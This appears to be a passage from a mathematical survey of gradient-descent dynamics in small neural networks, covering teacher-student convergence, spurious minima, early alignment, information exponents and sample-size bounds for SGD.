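Brutzkus and Globerson had studied this network with fixed, equal output weights. Here the student must learn both its filter w and its output weights a. The teacher has the same form, with a filter w\* of length 1 and output weights a\*. Each patch consists of p independent Gaussian coordinates, and the analysis uses the population loss. Training updates a vector v, and the student's filter is w = v/|v|, so the filter depends only on the direction of v.

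Let φ be the angle between the two filters, and let S and S\* be the sums of the student's and the teacher's output weights. ReLU outputs on different patches are independent, so their expected product is 1/(2π). On the same patch, Cho and Saul's formula gives g(φ)/(2π), where

g(φ) = sin φ + (π − φ) cos φ

falls from π at φ = 0 to 1 at a right angle and 0 at φ = π. The loss is then

L = (1/4π)[(S − S\*)² + (π − 1)(|a|² + |a\*|²) − 2(g(φ) − 1) a·a\*].

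The angle appears only in the last term, where the overlap a·a\* multiplies it. With |v| = 1, gradient flow gives

dφ/dt = −(a·a\*)(π − φ) sin φ/(2π).

If the overlap is positive, the filter turns towards the teacher. If the overlap is negative, the student's output weights mostly have the wrong signs, and the filter reduces the error by turning away from the teacher. Wrong signs also trap two ReLU neurons trained to fit a linear function when both output weights are positive.

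Du and colleagues show that if training converges with a non-zero overlap, there are only two possible endpoints. One is the teacher itself. At the other, the filter points exactly away from the teacher (φ = π), and setting the gradient with respect to a to zero gives

aᵢ = (πS\*/(k + π − 1) − aᵢ\*)/(π − 1).

For S\* = 0, this is a = −a\*/(π − 1), and the loss is still 78% of the loss of a student that outputs zero.

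### Conditions for success and failure

The sign of the overlap can change during training, so a proof has to track it. It follows

d(a·a\*)/dt = (1/2π)[−(π − 1) a·a\* + (g(φ) − 1)|a\*|² + S\*(S\* − S)].

Du and colleagues prove that training succeeds from any starting point with φ < π/2, a·a\* > 0 and |S| ≤ |S\*|, provided the steps are small enough. These three conditions continue to hold during training. While φ < π/2, g(φ) is above 1, so the second term is positive. The third term is not negative while |S| ≤ |S\*|, and this bound persists because S moves back whenever it reaches S\*. The overlap a·a\* therefore cannot fall to zero, and a positive overlap makes φ shrink.

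When training succeeds, it does so in two phases. The first takes on the order of 1/(ηβ cos φ₀) steps of size η, where φ₀ is the initial angle and β is the smaller of the initial values of a·a\* and (g(φ) − 1)|a\*|². For a random initial filter in p dimensions, cos φ₀ is only about 1/√p, so this phase is slow. It ends when the angle is clearly below 90° and a·a\* is a fixed fraction of |a\*|². After that, the error shrinks by a constant factor about every 1/η steps.

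In an experiment with 20 patches of 25 coordinates, the loss dropped quickly for about 10 steps, then slowly for about 200, then quickly again. The first drop comes from the sum S, which approaches its target about ten times faster than the other components of a.

The proof of failure uses the same equation with the signs reversed. Suppose that a·a\* < 0, that |S| ≤ |S\*|, and that

(1 − g(φ))|a\*|² ≥ 2S\*².

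The second term in the overlap's velocity is then at most −2S\*², and the third is at most 2S\*², so the overlap cannot become positive. The filter keeps turning away, which lowers g(φ) and preserves the condition, so training converges to the spurious point.

Training approaches this point much more slowly than it approaches the teacher. Near the teacher, the angle φ shrinks exponentially. Near the spurious point, the remaining angle ψ = π − φ shrinks at a rate proportional to ψ², so it falls like 1/t. The corresponding part of the excess loss is proportional to ψ³, so it falls like 1/t³.

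### How often each ending occurs

Du and colleagues draw the filter's direction uniformly and draw the vector a uniformly from a ball of radius |S\*|/√k, so |S| ≤ |S\*|. Reversing the sign of v, of a, or of both gives four possible starts. Exactly one has both φ < π/2 and a·a\* > 0, so a single random start succeeds with probability at least ¼, and trying all four guarantees success. The radius depends on the unknown S\*, but one can halve it after a failure and try again.

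When S\*² is small enough compared with |a\*|², with high probability one of the four starts also meets the conditions for failure. The ratio must be small because a random filter is nearly perpendicular to the teacher, so 1 − g(φ) is only about 1/√p. Success and failure then each have constant probability.

The next table gives the share of 5,000 random starts that reached the teacher with p = 6. Each column is for a different value of the ratio S\*²/|a\*|².

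| Patches k | Ratio 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 | (k + π − 1)/π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8.6 |
| 36 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 1 | 1 | 12.1 |
| 49 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 1 | 1 | 16.3 |
| 64 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 1 | 21.1 |
| 81 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 26.5 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 32.5 |

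The last column explains where failures stop. At the spurious point, the formula for aᵢ gives

a·a\* = (πS\*²/(k + π − 1) − |a\*|²)/(π − 1).

The overlap is negative only if the ratio is below (k + π − 1)/π. Above that limit it is positive, so a filter near the spurious point turns back towards the teacher and the point is a saddle. Every setting above the limit has a success rate of 1. The only setting below it that also does is k = 49 with ratio 16, just under the limit of 16.3.

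In the first column, S\* = 0, so the ball has radius zero and all output weights start at zero. The overlap then has the same sign as g(φ) − 1, which is positive exactly when the filter starts less than 90° from the teacher, as it does for half of all directions.

### Escape with injected noise

In *Towards Understanding the Importance of Noise in Training Neural Networks*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2019) change the algorithm instead of restarting from a different point, so that training can start at the spurious minimum and still reach the teacher. At each step they compute the gradient at a randomly displaced point (w + ξ, a + ε), apply it to the original weights, and then rescale w to length 1. The displacements ξ and ε are drawn uniformly from balls of radius ρ_w and ρ_a. On average, this descends a smoothed version of the loss.

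In the first phase, ρ_w is of order kp². The displacement is then far longer than the filter, so w + ξ points in an almost uniformly random direction. This matters because

g(φ) = 1 + (π/2) cos φ + ½ cos² φ + …,

and over uniformly random directions cos φ averages to zero while cos² φ averages to 1/p. The average of g is therefore about 1 + 1/(2p), slightly above 1, even if the undisplaced filter points exactly away from the teacher.

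For S\* = 0 and p = 6, the overlap settles near 0.04|a\*|² with noise, whereas without noise it settles at −0.47|a\*|² when the filter points away. This small positive value is enough to turn the filter around. Less noise might not work, because the filter's own direction shifts the average of cos φ by an amount of order 1/ρ_w, which could cancel the gain of 1/(2p).

Zhou and colleagues prove that the first phase brings the angle below 75° with high probability. The noise is too large for an accurate solution, so the second phase reduces it. The filter then converges, followed by the output weights. One-point convexity fails for this loss even close to the teacher, so the proof uses a weaker inequality for one group of weights at a time. For the filter, the average velocity u satisfies

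u·(w\* − w) ≥ c|w\* − w|² − γ,

where γ is a small error that depends on the noise.

The proven time is polynomial in k and p, but the step size must be at most of order 1/(k⁴p⁶). In the experiments, a much larger initial step size of 0.1 worked. The noise radius ρ_w started at 36 and shrank by a factor of 0.4 every 400 steps. All 1,000 runs in each setting of the table reached the teacher from the spurious minimum.

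Stochastic gradient descent with batches of four examples did so too, without injected noise. The theorems do not cover this case, because sampling noise depends on the current weights in a complicated way. The noise is still useful here because it comes from errors on individual examples, so it persists at the spurious minimum and vanishes at the teacher, where every error is zero.

The remedy has also been proved only for a student and teacher with the same architecture. Zhou and colleagues found that when the teacher has one filter and the student has two, the student can still have spurious minima that trap gradient descent.

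### Early alignment

In the convolutional network, whether training fails depends on the signs at initialization. A wide network with random signs has neurons of both signs in every direction, but *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) shows that training can still fail when the initial weights are small. This result is for the empirical loss on a finite training set, not the population loss with Gaussian inputs.

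Their network has m ReLU neurons with trainable output weights. All initial weights are of order λ/√m. Each output weight starts at least as large in magnitude as the norm of its neuron's input weights, so by balancedness it never changes sign.

While the weights are small, the errors are almost equal to minus the labels. For squared error, neuron j then approximately follows

dwⱼ/dt = aⱼD(wⱼ), daⱼ/dt = wⱼ·D(wⱼ),

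where D(w) is the sum of yₖxₖ over the training examples that activate w, divided by the number of examples n. The ratio u = wⱼ/aⱼ obeys

du/dt = D(wⱼ) − (u·D(wⱼ))u,

in which λ does not appear. Directions therefore settle in a time that does not depend on λ, while the weights need a time of order ln(1/λ) to become large. This is *early alignment*, which Maennel and colleagues had described heuristically in 2018.

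The final directions are stationary points of the function

G(w) = w·D(w) = (1/n) Σₖ yₖReLU(w·xₖ)

on the unit sphere. This is the correlation between the neuron's output and the labels, which also governs the first escape from the origin in Kumar and Haupt's analysis. Neurons with positive output weights climb G, and those with negative output weights descend it.

An *extremal vector* is a non-zero D(w) for which either D(w) or −D(w) activates exactly the same examples as w. A neuron that points along such a vector stops turning. Each set of examples that a neuron can activate has at most one extremal vector, and most data sets for which theorists have followed training to the end have only one or two in total.

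Boursier and Flammarion prove that, for small enough λ, each neuron either aligns closely with an extremal vector or becomes inactive on every example and stops moving. The theorem assumes that G has no saddles, and it excludes neurons that start almost exactly opposite the direction in which they would have to turn. The bound on λ depends on the data but not on the width m, so the result still holds as m tends to infinity. The survey *Compressive Sensing* (2026) describes extensions to ReLU networks with more than two layers as largely open.

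### Three points that a wide network fails to fit

Boursier and Flammarion apply the theorem to data sets of three points arranged in a V. One example has inputs −0.9, 0 and 0.9 and labels 1, 0.1 and 1. Each input gets a second coordinate equal to 1, which acts as a bias. Two ReLU neurons fit these points exactly:

f(x) = ReLU(1.056x + 0.05) + ReLU(−1.056x + 0.05),

up to rounding. The least-squares line is horizontal at height 0.7. Its loss, half the mean squared error, is 0.09, compared with 0.335 for a network that outputs zero.

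Boursier and Flammarion prove that, for all data close enough to this pattern and all small enough λ, the network's predictions on the three points converge to those of the least-squares line. This holds at any width, as long as some neuron with a positive output weight starts active. The proof has three phases.

In the first phase, the neurons align. The three input vectors, with their bias coordinates, have positive pairwise inner products, and all labels are positive, so a neuron that has a positive output weight and is active on any of the points turns towards all three until it is active on all of them. The only extremal vector is the average of the yₖxₖ, which is (0, 0.7) in the example. Neurons that start inactive on all three points never move, and neurons with negative output weights shrink.

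In the second phase, the aligned neurons grow to a small fixed size in a time of order ln(1/λ), then approach the least-squares line in a time that does not grow as λ shrinks. This approach is too short for the negative neurons to become large or for the positive ones to separate. Since the positive neurons are active on all three points, their combined output on the data is linear, with coefficient vector β = Σaⱼwⱼ over these neurons. Their common direction can still change as they grow, so the proof has to control direction and length together.

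The last phase uses a PL inequality around the bad point. The gradient with respect to each positive neuron's input weights is aⱼ times the gradient of the linear regression loss. If we ignore the negative neurons, the squared gradient near the least-squares line in the example is therefore at least about

0.75(L − 0.09).

The inequality has the usual form, but with the spurious point's loss in place of the global minimum, and it implies that the loss converges exponentially to 0.09. Boursier and Flammarion define the phase to end if the weights move too far or a positive neuron comes close to switching off on some data point, and they show that neither happens. They must also show that the negative neurons either shrink or act linearly on the data.

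Why does no other neuron grow and correct the fit? At the least-squares line, the errors in the example are −0.3, 0.6 and −0.3. Adding a weak neuron with input weights w and output weight a changes the loss at the rate

a(−0.1 ReLU(w·x₁) + 0.2 ReLU(w·x₂) − 0.1 ReLU(w·x₃)).

Because the ReLU is convex and x₂ is the midpoint of x₁ and x₃, the bracket is never positive, so a neuron with a negative output weight can never help. A neuron with a positive output weight would help if it were active on x₃ and inactive on x₁, but no such neuron remains after the first phase.

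Whether this endpoint is a local minimum depends on the initialization. If every output weight starts strictly larger in magnitude than the norm of its neuron's input weights, no output weight can reach zero, and the endpoint is a local minimum. If the neurons start exactly balanced, meaning these two quantities are equal, some neurons may shrink to zero, and the endpoint can then be a saddle.

If the input weights start larger than the output weights, some neurons can change sign during alignment. This leaves enough directions for training to fit this data set. Boursier and Flammarion report a larger example in which this does not help. The trained network was equivalent to five neurons, but the data required eight.

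### What the infinite-width theorem assumes

The three-point result seems to contradict a well-known theorem about very wide networks. *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* (Chizat and Bach, 2018) describes an infinitely wide network by the distribution of its neurons. The network's output is linear in this distribution, so the loss is convex in the distribution, though not in the weights.

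They prove that if gradient flow converges, its limit is a global minimum. For networks in which both layers scale, the assumptions are as follows.

- The loss is a smooth convex function of the network's output.
- A neuron's output is homogeneous of degree two in its weights.
- This output is differentiable in the weights, with a derivative that changes continuously at a bounded rate.
- The initial neurons cover all directions in weight space.
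- The distribution of neurons converges as training continues.
- A technical condition excludes certain pathological functions.

A second version replaces full homogeneity with homogeneity in the output weight alone and covers bounded activations such as the sigmoid. Neither version specifies how wide the network must be or how long training takes.

At a spurious limit, adding a weak neuron in some direction would lower the loss. If neurons still cover all directions, some already point that way, and by homogeneity they grow exponentially. This contradicts the assumption that the distribution converges.

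The three-point example violates the differentiability assumption. A neuron with a positive output weight has zero velocity while it is inactive on all three points, but if it were turned just far enough to activate x₁, its velocity would jump to a fixed positive size. All neurons that start active on only some of the points therefore turn towards the common direction at a speed bounded away from zero, and after a bounded time they leave a gap in the directions that neurons cover. If the velocity changed smoothly, neurons near the boundary would move arbitrarily slowly, and in an infinitely wide network some would always remain in every direction.

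Replacing the ReLU with a leaky ReLU on the same data confirms this explanation. A leaky ReLU has a nonzero slope where the ReLU is inactive, so some neurons in the previously inactive region start to move, but arbitrarily slowly. According to Boursier and Flammarion, an infinitely wide network then keeps neurons in every direction and fits the points. They expect leaky ReLU networks to still fail on some other data sets.

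Chizat and Bach recognised the problem with the ReLU and proved their result only for a version with differently parameterised weights. *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent Training for Two-layer ReLU-networks* (Wojtowytsch, 2020) treats the ordinary ReLU but requires a smooth distribution of inputs, so that a small change in a neuron's direction changes its activity only on a correspondingly small share of inputs. This condition holds for Gaussian inputs but not for a finite data set. Instead of assuming that the neurons converge, Wojtowytsch makes a weaker assumption about the limit of their velocity field.

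*On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (Petit, Poon and Peyré, 2026) extends earlier results to smooth relatives of the ReLU, such as GELU and SiLU, and to a single layer of softmax attention with infinitely many heads. It still assumes differentiable activations, initial neurons that cover the whole weight space, and convergence of the flow.

The theorem's conclusion can hold at modest widths. In one experiment, Chizat and Bach trained a ReLU student to match a teacher with 4 neurons on Gaussian inputs. The student failed with 5 neurons but succeeded with 10 and with 100.

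Larger initial weights also avoid the three-point failure. Without the factor 1/√m, a sufficiently wide network reaches zero training loss before its neurons have turned much. It then learns few useful directions and may predict poorly on new data.

### When the linear fit predicts better

A network that cannot reach zero training loss may still have learned the right function. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, study labels yₖ = xₖ·β\* + ηₖ, where β\* is a fixed vector and ηₖ is random noise. A wide enough network can fit these labels exactly, including the noise. Any other solution has a higher training loss, but fitting the noise does not improve predictions on new inputs.

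They prove that if the number of examples n is at least of order d³ log d and the initial scale λ is at most of order 1/d, gradient flow converges with high probability to

f(x) = ReLU(β₊·x) − ReLU(−β₋·x),

whatever the width. Here β₊ is the least-squares solution on the examples with x·β\* ≥ 0, and β₋ is the solution on the rest. With many examples both are close to β\*, so the function is nearly linear. Two opposed ReLU neurons of this kind are also the global minimum in the noiseless problem of Tinaz and colleagues. With noisy labels and a wide network, the same form of solution is spurious for the empirical loss.

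The proof again starts with early alignment. As n grows, D(w) approaches its expected value for all directions w at once, with an error of order √(d log n/n). The expected function has only two extremal directions, one close to β\* and the other close to −β\*. Positive neurons gather near the first and negative neurons near the second, and each group then grows until it reaches its own least-squares solution. As before, a local PL inequality keeps it there.

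The theorem assumes that the input distribution is symmetric and nearly the same in all directions, and that no input is almost perpendicular to β\*. The last condition excludes Gaussian inputs. Each output weight must also start with a magnitude at least twice the norm of its neuron's input weights.

Boursier and Flammarion dropped these restrictions in their experiments and trained a network of 10,000 neurons on Gaussian inputs in five dimensions with stochastic gradient descent. With up to roughly 3,000 examples, the network fitted the noisy labels exactly and predicted much worse than least squares. With more examples, it stopped fitting the noise, and its test loss fell close to the noise level. The share of neurons nearly parallel to the least-squares solution, with a cosine above 0.9 in absolute value, rose from 31% at 500 examples to 91% at 5,000.

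A few neurons still failed to align and later grew to fit individual points, so the test loss stayed slightly above that of least squares. In further experiments with a more complex teacher, GELU activations or the Adam optimiser, networks trained with large n also failed to fit the training data exactly.

The benefit depends on the true function. If the V in the three-point example reflects a real pattern rather than noise, the horizontal line fits the training data poorly and also predicts new data poorly.

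Diffusion models, which generate images, and transformers trained on many regression tasks also stop fitting their training data exactly once they have enough of it. Boursier and Flammarion suggest early alignment as one possible cause but do not know whether it operates in these models. Another explanation is that large steps make exact fits unstable. In Boursier and Flammarion's small networks, the fit remained inexact even with arbitrarily small steps, so instability cannot be the only cause in that setting.

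## From the population loss to finite samples and stochastic steps

Proofs about the population loss use a velocity that training runs cannot compute, so real training estimates it with an average over examples. The error in this estimate does the most harm near a stationary point, where the true velocity is so small that a slight error can exceed it.

In phase retrieval in d dimensions, a random start has an overlap of about 1/√d with the teacher, and the population velocity of the overlap is of the same order. An average over n examples has an error of about 1/√n in any fixed direction, while the whole error vector has length about √(d/n). So n can be of order d if only the error along the teacher has to be smaller than the velocity, but must be of order d² if the whole error vector has to be.

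When a step uses new examples, the error at that step is independent of the current weights. If training reuses examples, the weights come to depend on them, and errors in the same direction can recur at every step.

### Fresh samples and the information exponent

In *Online Stochastic Gradient Descent on Non-Convex Losses from High-Dimensional Inference*, Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) analyse *one-pass* training, in which each step uses one new example. The student w and the teacher w\* are unit vectors, and the population loss is a function φ(m) of their overlap m = w·w\*. Each step moves w against the gradient of the loss on the new example, with step size η/d, then rescales w to length 1.

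The *information exponent* k is the order of the first non-zero derivative of φ at m = 0. It measures how flat the population loss is around the directions perpendicular to the teacher, where almost every random start lies. For Gaussian inputs, squared error and the same activation f in student and teacher,

φ(m) = 2 Σⱼ uⱼ²(1 − mʲ) + constant,

where uⱼ is the coefficient of f on the Hermite polynomial of degree j. The exponent is therefore the lowest degree, from 1 upwards, that appears in f. It is 1 for the ReLU and 2 for z² and |z|. Small changes to f can alter it: z and z³ both have exponent 1, but z³ − 3z is itself the third Hermite polynomial and has exponent 3.

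For small m, the velocity of the overlap is about cm^(k−1) for some c > 0. Without noise, and with time s = ηt/d after t steps, the overlap follows

dm/ds = cm^(k−1), m(0) ≈ 1/√d.

For k = 1 the overlap grows linearly and reaches a fixed size in a time that does not depend on d. For k = 2 it grows like e^(cs), which takes about (ln d)/(2c). For k ≥ 3 the equation gives

m(s)^(−(k−2)) = m(0)^(−(k−2)) − c(k − 2)s,

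so the overlap stays small until s is about d^((k−2)/2)/(c(k − 2)) and then shoots up.

### Drift and noise

With one random example per step, the overlap changes approximately as

m(t + 1) = m(t) + (η/d)(c m(t)^(k−1) + ξ(t)).

The first term in the bracket is the *drift*, which comes from the population loss. The second is mean-zero noise whose typical size does not shrink with d. At the start the drift is only about d^(−(k−1)/2), so in phase retrieval the noise in a single step is about √d times as large.

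Over T steps, the drift adds up in proportion to T. The noise terms form a martingale, meaning that each has mean zero given the earlier steps, so their sum grows only like √T. The total drift therefore overtakes the total noise eventually, after about d^(k−1) steps. For k ≥ 3 this number of steps determines the sample size, while for k = 1 and k = 2 the overlap needs more steps than this to grow, and that growth time determines the sample size.

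The same balance limits the step size η. After T steps, the accumulated noise is about η√T/d. This must stay below the initial overlap of 1/√d, so η can be at most about √(d/T). For k = 3 and T = d², this limit is 1/√d. Larger steps also lengthen w sideways, and the rescaling then shrinks the overlap.

Ben Arous and colleagues prove that these sample sizes are correct up to logarithmic factors.

| Exponent k | Example | Training fails if n is far below | Training succeeds if n is far above |
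|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ReLU | d | d |
| 2 | z² | d log d | d log² d |
| 3 | z³ − 3z | d² | d² log² d |
| k ≥ 3 | Hermite polynomial of degree k | d^(k−1) | d^(k−1) log² d |

The theorems assume a positive initial overlap and suitable step sizes. For even k, assuming a positive overlap loses no generality, because a start with negative overlap approaches −w\* in the same way.

Once the overlap has reached a fixed size, on the order of d more samples bring it close to 1, whatever the exponent. For k ≥ 2, the initial search therefore uses nearly all of the data in high dimensions. When k = 2, this imbalance grows slowly with d, because the later phase's share shrinks only like 1/log d. For d = 3,000, the population flow in phase retrieval spends 58% of its time going from m = 1/√d to 0.5 and the rest going from 0.5 to 0.99. For z³ − 3z, the first part takes 95% of the time.

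In Ben Arous and colleagues' experiments at d = 3,000, phase retrieval used 300,000 samples and z³ − 3z used 90 million. Runs from random starts left the search phase at very different times. Runs that started at m = 0.5 followed the population flow closely for both activations and needed at most 1.5 million samples. A population-level proof therefore describes the phase after the search well, but it cannot be used to predict when a particular noisy run will enter that phase.

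If the student's activation g differs from the teacher's f, training may fail even with unlimited data. The loss is −2Σⱼ uⱼ(f)uⱼ(g)mʲ plus a constant, where m is the overlap. If this equals −m² + m⁴ plus a constant, the overlap rises from its small initial value but settles at 1/√2. If the first non-zero term in m has even degree k and a positive coefficient, m = 0 is a local minimum, and training does not leave it in polynomial time.

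### Smaller samples from reused data

The bounds in the table apply to one-pass training on the given loss, and other methods can do better. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (Lee, Oko and colleagues, 2024) points out that smoothing the loss lowers the required sample size from about d^(k−1) to about d^(k/2). This roughly matches a lower bound for efficient methods that use the labels only through noisy averages of the form E[yh(x)], with h chosen by the method.

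Reusing examples gets around that bound. Consider a single neuron with activation σ, and train it on the *correlation loss* −yσ(w·x), which omits the student's own square from the squared error. Starting from w = 0, one step on an example (x, y) gives w = ησ′(0)yx. A second step on the same example adds

ηyσ′(ησ′(0)|x|²y)x.

The label has now passed through σ′, although the loss is unchanged. For y = z³ − 3z, where z is the input's component along the teacher, E[yz] is zero, so the first step does not move the neuron towards the teacher on average. If σ′ has a quadratic term, the second step contains y³, and because E[y³z] = 324, this term pulls the neuron towards the teacher as if the exponent were 1.

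The same thing happens in a batch of n examples. After one step, each example contributes an amount proportional to ηy|x|²/n to its own w·x. Since |x|² is about d, this contribution stays roughly constant as d grows in proportion to n.

*The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) proves that two steps on one such batch can be enough to reach a fixed overlap with the teacher. In an experiment with z³ − 3z, 5,000 dimensions and 15,000 examples, the overlap became clearly non-zero after two steps, while one-pass training learned nothing in two steps.

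The relevant quantity is now the *generative exponent*, the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can produce. It is at most 2 for every polynomial. Lee, Oko and colleagues prove that a two-layer network can learn any polynomial of z from on the order of d samples, up to powers of log d. Their algorithm reuses each minibatch and trains the two layers one after the other.

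Reusing samples helps only if the step size is large enough. If it is too small, σ′ is nearly constant over the range that the labels reach, and the second step repeats the first. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) finds a learning-rate threshold below which reuse brings no improvement over about d^(k−1) samples. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) proves that ordinary one-pass training, which reuses no samples, still needs roughly d^(k−1) steps on the correlation loss for k ≥ 2, even without the rescaling to unit length.

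Symmetric targets do not benefit in the same way. If y is even in z, so is every function of y, and none of these functions correlates with z. Dandi and colleagues prove that no fixed number of steps on a batch of order d finds the teacher for such targets, which include phase retrieval. The separation of two students from the bisector of two equal teachers involves the same symmetry. These targets have generative exponent 2, so reuse can save at most the factor log d, and a proof has to analyze training on the reused data over a number of steps that grows with d.

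### One data set for the whole run

When training reuses a fixed data set, the weights after the first step depend on the examples. The gradient at those weights is then no longer an average of independent terms, so the usual bounds on averages do not apply. Tinaz and colleagues avoid the problem by proving a bound that holds for all possible weights at once, including those reached during training.

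For two unit vectors u and v, consider the matrix

M(u, v) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1(u·xᵢ ≥ 0) 1(v·xᵢ ≥ 0) xᵢxᵢᵀ,

which averages over the examples that activate both. Tinaz and colleagues prove that, if

n ≥ C d log²(1/δ)/δ²,

then with probability at least 1 − 3e^(−cd), M(u, v) is within δ of its expected value for every pair u, v. A count suggests why order d samples can suffice. A vector affects M only through the set of examples it activates. Planes through the origin can split n points in d dimensions in at most roughly (en/d)^d ways, not 2ⁿ. The logarithm of this number is proportional to d when n/d is fixed, and the chance of a large error for any one split is exponentially small in n.

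For the two neurons that learn a·x, the bound on M implies that the empirical and population gradients with respect to w₁ differ by at most

v₁δ(|v₁w₁ − a| + |v₂w₂ + a|).

This error shrinks near both of the stationary points that matter for a successful run. Near the origin, the dominant part of the velocity, v₁a/2, is small because v₁ is small, but the error also has a factor of v₁. With δ = 1/200, the error is at most about 2% of the dominant part, which is the margin that the cone argument in the growth phase leaves for gradient errors.

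Near the solution, the bracketed term goes to zero. The labels contain no noise, so a student that matches the teacher has zero error on every example, and the empirical gradient is zero there, just like the population gradient. The gradient error stays a small fraction of the remaining distance, so convergence remains exponential all the way to the solution. An error of constant size would stop training at some distance from it.

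The linear target is favourable because the initial pull on a neuron's direction does not weaken as d grows. A constant relative error is therefore good enough from the first step, and n proportional to d suffices. In phase retrieval, an error of constant size would be about √d times larger than the initial overlap.

The non-strict saddles of the two-neuron problem remain on finite data, and they become local minima of the empirical loss if no example is exactly perpendicular to a. As with split ReLU neurons, a small enough change in the weights does not alter which examples are active, so it affects the error only on the active examples. The student already fits those exactly, so the change cannot lower the loss. The cone argument still keeps the weights far from these points.

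In the last phase, Tinaz and colleagues track the population loss along the steps that training takes on the empirical loss. They show that the population loss falls by a constant factor per step despite the gradient errors. They do not apply smooth optimisation theory to the empirical loss because ReLUs also give it kinks.

### Single examples grouped into blocks

The gradient on a single example can be far from the population gradient, so the bound of Tinaz and colleagues does not directly cover stochastic gradient descent. Tsikouras and colleagues extend the analysis to steps that each use one example drawn at random from a fixed data set. They also allow any width of at least two, provided that at least a quarter of the output weights are positive and at least a quarter are negative.

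Their proof groups K consecutive steps into a block and compares the total movement with one step along the population gradient. The blocks exist only in the proof, while the algorithm updates both layers after every example. The comparison has three sources of error:

- **Sampling.** Given the past, the expected gradient at each step is the empirical gradient. The deviations form a martingale, and their average over a block is at most of order D/√K, where D is d plus a term logarithmic in the width, the accuracy and the failure probability.
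- **Finite data.** The empirical gradient differs from the population gradient. The uniform bound of Tinaz and colleagues covers this difference at all weights.
- **Movement.** The weights change during the block by an amount of order Kτ, where τ is the step size in normalised units.

Let ε be the target accuracy and ℓ = ln(1/ε). The phase analysis tolerates a total error of order ε/ℓ. The sampling error then requires K to be of order D²ℓ²/ε², and the movement requires Kτ to be of order ε/ℓ. Together they give

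τ ≈ ε³/(D²ℓ³).

Training needs a data set of about d/ε² examples and takes about D²/ε³ steps, both up to logarithmic factors, so the updates use each example about d/ε times on average.

The proof has to measure each error relative to the neuron's current size, because the neurons start so small that an absolute error of order ε could change their direction or even reduce them to zero. Balancedness holds approximately for each step but not for an average of gradients taken at different weights, so the proof treats it separately and adds up its drift step by step.

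With these estimates, the phases from the population proof still apply. Every neuron comes within an angle of order ε ln(1/ε) of a or −a, depending on the sign of its output weight, and the root-mean-square error on new inputs falls to order ε|a|. The theorem covers training only up to the finite time at which these bounds are reached. At widths above two, several neurons can share one direction, which again makes the loss cubic near a solution and violates the PL inequality there.

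The proof requires a very small step size τ. With all unspecified constants set to 1, it would need τ ≈ 10⁻⁷ for a network of 16 neurons in 20 dimensions, with ε and the failure probability both at 0.1. The experiments used τ = 0.003 and 2,000 examples, and all 20 runs at each of the widths 4, 16 and 64 succeeded. All runs that drew a new example at every step also succeeded.

The initial scale matters more. In runs with 16 neurons, the largest final angle was typically 0.003 radians at the smallest scale and 0.037 at a scale 30 times larger. At even larger scales, no run reached the required loss within 30,000 steps, and the angles were between 0.11 and 0.76. A large initial scale may explain why no neuron aligned with a or −a in the four-neuron example of Tinaz and colleagues.

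### Traps that exist only on finite data

The population loss of phase retrieval has no spurious local minima, but the empirical loss can have many. *Complex Dynamics in Simple Neural Networks* (Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues, 2020) studies gradient flow on the empirical loss for student vectors of fixed length, with n examples in d dimensions. In simulations with d = 16,384, training failed at n/d = 6, succeeded in only some runs at 12, and succeeded quickly at 18 and 24.

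To find out why the failed runs got stuck, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues shuffled the labels, which removes all information about the teacher. The loss then slowly approached a definite level. With the true labels, the loss first fell to the same level, and the successful runs then left it for the global minimum. The researchers identify this level with *threshold states*, a term from the physics of disordered systems for the most numerous minima. The smallest curvature at such a minimum is zero, so a slight change in the landscape can destabilise it.

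More data provides that change. The Hessian at a threshold state is a large random matrix whose eigenvalues form a continuous band. The teacher adds a weak signal to this matrix. Below a critical value of n/d, the signal has no visible effect on the smallest eigenvalues. Above it, one eigenvalue separates from the band, which is known as a *BBP transition*, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. This eigenvalue becomes negative and its eigenvector has a non-zero overlap with the teacher, so the trap becomes a saddle with an escape direction towards the teacher.

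In a run with d = 2,048 and n/d = 10, the eigenvalue separated after about 1,210 iterations, just as the loss crossed the threshold level, and the run then found the teacher. For very large d, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues predict a critical ratio of 13.8. They derived this value with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, and further approximations. The success at a ratio of 10 does not refute this prediction, because the simulations show that the transition shifts considerably with d. Gradient flow is far from optimal here, since the best known efficient algorithm recovers the teacher at ratios as low as 1.13.

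Gradient flow can succeed while spurious minima remain. *Who is Afraid of Big Bad Minima?* (2019) found this in a related problem, the recovery of a signal from a noisy matrix and a noisy tensor. The minima with the largest basins of attraction became unstable towards the signal first. Many minima with lower loss were still stable at that point, but they did not trap the flow. *The Role of the Time-Dependent Hessian in High-Dimensional Optimization* (2024) follows the Hessian of phase retrieval throughout the descent and calculates the ratios and times at which the direction towards the teacher appears.

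A rigorous result with n proportional to d came in 2026. Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*, first show that it fails for the correlation loss with the activation z². For a student of length 1, the flow on a fixed data set turns w towards the top eigenvector of

A = (2/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ.

With infinite data, A has eigenvalue 6 along the teacher and 2 in every other direction. On finite data, the example with the largest label, which is about 2 ln n, contributes an eigenvalue of about 4d ln(n)/n. This exceeds 6 when n is below roughly ⅔d ln n, and w then turns towards that example. Kovačević and colleagues prove that the final overlap tends to zero whenever n is far below d log d. The wrong direction is then the global minimum of the empirical loss, so a better method of escaping saddles could not help.

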